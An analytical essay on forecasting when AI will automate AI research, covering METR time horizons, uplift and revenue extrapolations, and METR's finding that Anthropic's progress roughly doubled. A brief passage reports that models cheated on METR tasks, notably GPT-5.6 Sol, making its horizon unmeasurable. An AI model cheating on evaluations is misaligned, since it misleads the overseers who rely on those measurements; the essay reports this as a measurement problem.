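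Faster growth also makes the choice of hypothesis matter less. The medians for short horizons and for evolution are ten orders of magnitude apart. Computing power would take 18 years to grow by that much at 3.6-fold a year, but just under ten at 10.7-fold.

But ten more years at that pace would require enormous spending. If a run cost a billion dollars today and costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost 1% of the American economy, Cotra's limit, in under five years. Developers have also gained computation by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year and could last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely, since the hardware and algorithms would be out of date before they finished. If runs stopped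 lengthening, training computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

The supply of chips may be a tighter limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the yearly growth factor of training compute. The leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the total supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the wait in the earlier example would lengthen from 4.7 years to 8.3, or from 2.8 to 3.8 if efficiency kept tripling each year.

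### Why forecasters stopped using the brain

In 2020, forecasters had little choice but to compare AI with biology. The best models could do almost no extended work by themselves, so nobody could measure how close they were to doing a researcher's job. METR's time horizons have since given forecasters a measure to extrapolate that resembles a researcher's work. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) contains a forecast for the end of 2026 that starts from the past growth of time horizons and uses no estimate of the brain.

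The AI Futures Project kept effective compute but changed how it sets the threshold. In its original model, the group estimated the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, then used METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute would produce it. The forecast therefore depends on whether success on METR's programming tasks carries over to real work in an AI company, and on how long a task an AI must complete before it can replace the programmers. These questions replace biological estimates, such as how many operations a neuron performs and how many worms lived in the Cambrian.

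## What do trends in task length and coding speed imply?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizons. Extrapolating them is one way to estimate when AI will automate scientific research.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses estimates. Each AI model gets six attempts at every task, and reviewers check for attempts in which it cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

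$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5's horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58. Success falls slowly on this curve, so the model would still complete about a fifth of the tasks that take people ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

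Near a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are also longer than an experienced employee's would be, because the people METR pays have never seen the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

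### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, it will reach a required length at

$$\text{date} = \text{date of measurement} + D \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{required horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

where $D$ is the doubling time. Suppose automation requires an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. In March 2026 METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The required horizon is 645 times as long, which is about 9.3 doublings.

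METR's original estimate of the doubling time, based on models going back to 2019, was about seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2024 then came out at 89 days. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, used slower rates for their forecasts, with Kokotajlo choosing 4 months and Lifland 4.5. The table shows the date for several combinations:

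| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | August 2027 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | June 2028 | April 2029 | August 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | November 2028 | November 2029 | July 2032 |

If the required horizon is one working year, the fastest and slowest rates give dates more than three years apart. Tripling that horizon delays the date by less than a year at any of these rates.

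Errors in the human times matter fairly little for the same reason. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes four months. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test whether this distorted the doubling time.

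Doubling the length of a task may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time that includes the period when leading models' horizons were in this easier range may be too short for forecasting.

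Growth could also be faster than exponential. If AI ever becomes as reliable as people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, which doubling at a steady pace can never produce. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 9.3 doublings would then take 25 months instead of 37, ending in April 2028, and the horizon would become infinite in July 2029.

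METR fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, to data from models released between 2019 and March 2025. The exponential curve fitted much better, and METR saw no sign that growth was slowing. This is good evidence about past growth, but it can't rule out later acceleration. Lifland and colleagues count the disagreement about acceleration among the method's "huge weaknesses", because different assumptions produce vastly different dates.

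### How long and how reliable?

Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers and so count as an "Automated Coder". Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland and colleagues now doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

Part of the difficulty is that few pieces of work are really a year long. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, questions whether the concept still works for tasks of several weeks. It argues that people can rarely split up a one-hour task such as fixing a bug, which suggests that larger projects are easier to divide. If so, an AI that could handle one-month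 tasks and divide larger projects well might be enough, and the first row of the table would be the relevant one.

The date also depends on the required success rate. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. If horizons double every four months, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours by about July 2028, nine months before the 80% horizon would.

Companies might instead want an AI that succeeds 99% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's curve gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but the curve isn't reliable so far from the data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar.

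### Do the results carry over to real work?

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when its work was scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

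OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides evidence from inside an AI company. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An average horizon therefore hides large differences between parts of the same research programme.

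In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that such figures undermine forecasts based on METR's trend. He finds that time horizons on real work at OpenAI are much shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the real-work horizons at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

OpenAI's figures support his point about length more clearly than his point about growth. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long. Unless the mix of tasks changed, the length they could handle at a modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. The length they could handle at an 80% success rate may still have grown slowly, and a company that wants to leave its agents unsupervised would care more about that length.

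Even if AI's time horizon on real work follows the same trend, it would reach any given length later. If the 50% horizon were 2.5 hours on real research tasks and 40 hours on METR's tasks, real work would be four doublings behind. At four months per doubling, automation would come 16 months later than METR's tasks suggest.

The gap may be widest for research judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to a skill such as choosing a research direction, because success is hard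 to define and may take a long time to confirm.

Lifland and colleagues cite preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those results also come from tasks with checkable answers, so they don't show that AI has the judgement it lacked in METR's tests. A trend in task length is therefore better evidence about when an Automated Coder will arrive than about when a Superhuman AI Researcher or PASTA will.

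### Beyond 16 hours

By February 2026, METR (2026) considered even its enlarged task set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of the tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that estimates of longer horizons are unreliable.

Cheating made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. METR calculated a horizon of about 11 hours counting cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours excluding them, and more than 270 hours counting them as successes. The highest and lowest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

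In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. One was a version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. Such tests can reveal important strengths and weaknesses, but five tasks are too few to support a precise trend.

METR's newer measurement, published on November 20, 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

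If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, reaching 2,000 hours would take 5.6 more doublings, or about 20 months. That gives July 2028, the same date as the calculation from Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon. The match suggests that the trend continued through most of 2026. It doesn't show whether 2,000 hours is the right requirement or whether the trend will last until 2028.

### Extrapolating uplift instead

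In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a method that avoids choosing a required horizon. It starts from coding uplift, meaning the uplift of software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues subtract 1 and assume that the remainder, the extra speed, grows exponentially:

$$\text{date} = \text{today} + D \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{required uplift} - 1}{\text{current uplift} - 1}\right)$$

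Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
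| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The evidence that AI currently speeds up coding is weak. METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced developers by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. In February 2026, METR reported a newer study that found a speedup factor between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

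Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, with a geometric mean of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. They may really have gained more than METR's volunteers, since they work at a company that builds the models. But Lifland and colleagues think the employees probably overestimated, and Infobae reports that in its study of Anthropic, METR gave little weight to later staff polls. Kokotajlo also considered researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7, which covered all AI research labour. The uplift for coding alone would presumably be higher.

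OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question that is harder to answer carelessly. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its size, that would imply an uplift of about 1.7x, since 60% of the staff with AI would do as much as all of them without it. The question is close to the test for an Automated Coder, which would require an answer of 100%. By that measure, OpenAI was still well short of an Automated Coder in October.

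The AI Futures Project has overestimated uplift before. It wrote *AI 2027* before METR published the slowdown result, and later acknowledged that its uplift figure for early 2025 had been too high. It put uplift in late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of that year.

The doubling time also comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys. Employees' estimates of their speedup rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the extra speed grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

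If employees always overstate the extra speed by the same factor, the doubling time is still correct, but it will be wrong if that factor changes. Suppose employees were right about the uplift of 1.25 at the start but reported 4 at the end, when the true uplift was 2. The extra speed would have grown only fourfold, and the doubling time before any correction for Mythos Preview would be 3.5 months instead of two. If AI was slowing developers down in early 2025, uplift from that period can't be used as an earlier starting point, because the extra speed would be negative and couldn't grow exponentially into a positive number.

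Lifland and colleagues lowered the required uplift to 20 from 32, the median in their larger model, because that model doesn't account for the possibility that AI will do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32 would delay the date by only about four months. The date depends little on the required uplift, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons, but uplift's current level and growth rate are harder to measure.

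### Revenue and the combined forecasts

The third method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. Lifland and colleagues compare it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder.

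Revenue is easy to count, but it depends on much more than AI's ability. A company can earn more by using a larger share of its computing power to serve customers. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that competition could hold revenue down even as AI improved, and that some revenue might come from deals in which suppliers finance their customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters assumed that growth would soon slow and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

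Each forecaster gave the three methods his own weights, and the group gave most weight to uplift. They then adjusted the results for things the model leaves out:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

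Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date from the simple uplift formula. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more coding tasks and begins to speed up its own development. He also moved his forecast one month earlier because progress seemed to be running at about 75% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He said he had guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But he chose all the inputs himself, and the methods share a model of how quickly AI improves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be.

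Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered the probabilities it gave him. For an Automated Coder by January 2030, he went from 70% to 60%, and for one by January 2035, from nearly 90% to 80%. He worried that AI's technical skill might improve faster than its reasoning about what is true or its tendency to do what people want, and that these weaknesses could then hold back coding. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The group has since revised its forecasts in the AI Futures Project's November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

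## How much sooner does it come if AI speeds up its own development?

The AI Futures Project's full model predicts an earlier Automated Coder than its simple uplift formula does, partly because AI in the model helps to build better AI. How much sooner this brings it depends on how fast AI progress is now and whether it keeps accelerating.

Suppose that automating AI research would take four more years at the historical pace. If progress runs at a constant 1.7 times that pace, the wait is 4/1.7, or about 2.4 years. If the pace starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, the wait $T$ comes from adding up the progress made along the way:

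$$\int_0^T 1.7 \times 2^{t}\,dt = \frac{1.7\,(2^T-1)}{\ln 2} = 4$$

This gives about 1.4 years. A more cautious assumption is that only the extra 0.7, the part due to AI, doubles each year, while the rest of the work goes on as before. The wait is then 1.7 years. The same calculation for other amounts of remaining work gives:

| Years of work left at the historical pace | Wait if the pace stays at 1.7 | Wait if the extra 0.7 doubles yearly | Wait if the whole pace doubles yearly |
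|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 4 | 2.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 5.9 years | 3.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 20 | 11.8 years | 4.1 years | 3.2 years |

Compounding shortens long forecasts the most. If two forecasters' estimates of the remaining work differ tenfold, their predicted waits also differ tenfold at a constant pace, but less than fourfold if the pace doubles every year. Much of their disagreement about the date then depends on whether the pace can keep doubling.

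### When does progress feed on itself?

Economists often model research as effort that produces improvements, with each improvement harder to find than the last. For AI software, the standard equation is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,E^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

Here $S$ is software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability a given amount of computation provides, and $E$ is research effort. The left side is the growth rate of $S$, and $a$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers hinder or duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

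Davidson and the research group Forethought use a condition that depends on one number, $r = \lambda/\beta$. To keep software improving at the same rate after it has doubled in efficiency, a company needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research effort. This is four times as much if $r$ is 0.5, twice as much if $r$ is 1, and 1.4 times as much if $r$ is 2.

With human researchers, the extra effort has to come from hiring. Once AI does all the research, it comes from better software, because doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds more effort than the next doubling requires, so progress speeds up without any new chips. If $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

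The value of $r$ matters less for the near future than the word "explosion" suggests. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes four months, six doublings take 20 months when $r$ is 1.25, 24 months when it is 1, and 30 months when it is 0.8. The difference between accelerating and slowing progress becomes large only after many more doublings.

The condition also applies to a company where AI has already automated the research. Before that point, the pace can rise because AI takes over more of the work, even if $r$ is below 1. The value of $r$ therefore matters more for what happens after research is automated than for when that happens, and automated research need not arrive late even if AI software never improves explosively.

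The condition also depends on experiments, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run. Suppose that effort depends equally on the number of researchers and experiments, so that $E = \sqrt{\text{researchers} \times \text{experiments}}$. If the number of experiments stays fixed, doubling the researchers raises $E$ by only 41%, and $r$ has to be above 2 for progress to keep accelerating. But more efficient software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a company can learn what it needs from small experiments that use half as much computing power after each doubling of software efficiency, $r$ only has to be above 1 again. If it can learn only from training runs as large as its biggest, running small experiments with less computing power won't help.

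### Why faster staff don't make an equally fast company

The need for experiments also keeps the pace multiplier below employees' uplift. Anthropic's doubled pace and the 12-fold uplift its staff reported could both be right if 45% of a project's time went to things AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for training runs. Making the other 55% of the work 12 times as fast would cut the project's length to $0.45 + 0.55/12$ of the original, or about half.

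In that case the company is already close to a ceiling, since even infinitely fast staff could only make it 2.2 times as fast. A different assumption removes the ceiling. Faster staff might plan experiments more carefully and analyse them more thoroughly, and so learn more from the same computing power. If the pace multiplier were the uplift raised to the power 0.28, a 12-fold uplift would again double the pace, but a bigger uplift would keep helping:

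| Uplift of staff | Pace if 45% of the work cannot speed up | Pace if faster staff get more from each experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Each of these assumptions fits the observed 12-fold uplift and doubled pace, but they lead to very different forecasts. The power of 0.28 comes from fitting that one observation, and the 12-fold figure is doubtful.

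Counts of code overstate AI's effect on a company even more than self-reported uplift may. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's *Notes* summarises an argument by its researcher Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies an uplift of more than 2 for individual researchers from coding agents alone. Kwa was arguing that the uplift was large, but 2 is much less than 8. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it for purposes that were not worth the trouble before.

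Employees also disagree about what AI can do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes an Anthropic survey of 18 researchers about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four others gave it an even chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. Todd accepts that uplift was growing quickly but doubts its reported size, and thinks it was probably too small to explain why Mythos Preview was so capable.

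METR (2026) raised similar doubts in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the size of Anthropic's staff survey and the framing of its questions, and concluded that the results gave little evidence about the level of risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By August, METR had begun to look for such a speedup at Anthropic.

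### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI) quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on running AI agents, and surveys of uplift by team. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

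METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Most staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This was a substantial change of mind for METR, whose staff had expected diminishing returns and a dependence on growing computing power to make any large acceleration difficult.

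The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which adds many benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models' scores are important to this result because they make it much harder to believe that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old speed. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

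A one-off jump in progress and a lasting acceleration affect the date very differently. If Mythos Preview had brought a one-off gain worth six months, four years of remaining work would take three and a half. If the pace has doubled and stays doubled, the same work will take two years.

Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn as it added newer models. According to thezvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5. The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

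### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more computing power, but its use had been growing before October 2025 too. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

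AI could double a company's pace without doing research alone. METR's interviewees said that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this situation in May. Because the AI relied on people, Anthropic was still some way from a Superhuman AI Researcher, which must work without them.

Readers can do little to check the 80% figure, so accepting it mostly means trusting METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. It also warned that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how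 to combine it.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

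Both organisations have interests a reader should consider. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. But the same finding could bring the company closer to safety obligations and regulation. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though the companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

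### Was the earlier pace unusually slow?

One reason METR gives for why it could be overestimating the acceleration is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only one method, so it understates the uncertainty.

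If both calculations use the same recent pace for Anthropic, earlier progress about a quarter slower than the industry's would explain the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Some of the acceleration would then come from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which is real progress but can't continue once it takes the lead.

The industry as a whole was already moving quickly during METR's comparison period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, just after the period starts. METR's time horizons accelerated less, by 40%, in October 2024. So Anthropic's doubling, if it is real, comes on top of an earlier increase elsewhere.

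But the 2024 acceleration also shows that progress can nearly double in speed for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. A similar new training method could have started Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, which would fit METR's view that other causes mattered more then.

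METR bases its claim about AI's share on more than the timing. Its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI use having doubled the pace, and it saw internal analyses that aren't public. Even if AI contributed much less than 80%, the date could still move closer, because a faster pace shortens the wait whatever its cause. But there would be less reason to expect further acceleration, since a new training method doesn't automatically lead to the next one the way better AI might.

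### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

The index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, which METR warns could also exaggerate the acceleration. Naam's objection to time-horizon forecasts, that AI does much worse on real research work than on tests, applies here too. So does METR's finding, listed in its *Notes*, that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular coding benchmark's automatic tests.

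Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, it estimates that the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks.

If horizons double every four months, real work is only four to six months behind METR's tasks, and Redwood Research did not think this gap was growing quickly. The objection would be much stronger if real work were falling further behind each year, because we could then infer little about research from the acceleration on the index.

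There is some evidence that acceleration depends on what developers train their models to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested whether four measures of progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Three did, but the fourth, an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, fitted a single straight line. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If training also neglects the skill of choosing good research directions, that skill could improve at the old pace while coding improves faster.

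But METR thinks it could be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates have risen further recently, more automation could speed up progress again, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. Much of AI research is also easy to check, since researchers can measure whether a training method lowers the cost of reaching a given score. A skill gap that delayed biology by decades might delay AI research by only a year or two.

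### Anthropic's count of automated work

Another measure that doesn't rely on benchmarks is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's AI research and development by how much of the work AI does. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight.

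Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any area. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most used internal platform.

These two figures can support very different dates. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which many technologies follow as they spread, would pass 50% in October 2026 and 90% by about February 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and got a date between those two projections. He expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and thought the research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

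A rising share doesn't necessarily mean that AI is replacing people's work. Suppose employees do 100 units of research, and AI leads another 35 units that nobody would have done without it. AI would lead 26% of the total, even though people would do as much as before. Whether the index works this way depends on how Anthropic weights tasks. Anthropic also acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

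Even if AI led every task, the company would not have reached Cotra's threshold for full automation, because AL4 still includes human oversight. The people overseeing AI might be doing very little, or catching the few mistakes that would ruin months of research. Seeing what happens without them would show which is true, but the index doesn't test that.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI, commits the company to a definition of "dramatic acceleration" that is closer to the pace multiplier. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the definition requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that automation is plausibly the cause.

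In August Anthropic did not believe its models had reached this threshold. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's public report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

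The case for acceleration rests heavily on this one company. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its planned automated researcher, but METR's study did not cover OpenAI. The date in question is when the first company automates its research, so one company is enough, as long as METR has measured it correctly.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

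Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's report. They all now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously expected it soonest, with a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

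They first estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures give roughly the same number if AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a multiplicative scale, since $2^{0.8}$ is 1.74. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speedup gives 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone.

The 1.7 counts only the acceleration due to AI, but acceleration from other causes also shortens the wait. If the total pace stays at twice the normal rate, four years of work take two years, not 2.4. The forecasters need the smaller number because only AI's contribution should grow as AI improves. They considered the 1.7 five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

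They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
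| Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Full AI Futures Model, using only runs that match METR's figures | February 2027 |

The research-taste method assumes that AI's judgement about experiments keeps improving at its recent rate, with no further speedup from automation. It gives a date of July or September 2027 for a SAR, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in its inputs. This suggests that a SAR could arrive that year even if AI's contribution stopped growing. But the method requires a measure of research taste, and there is much less evidence about that than about coding.

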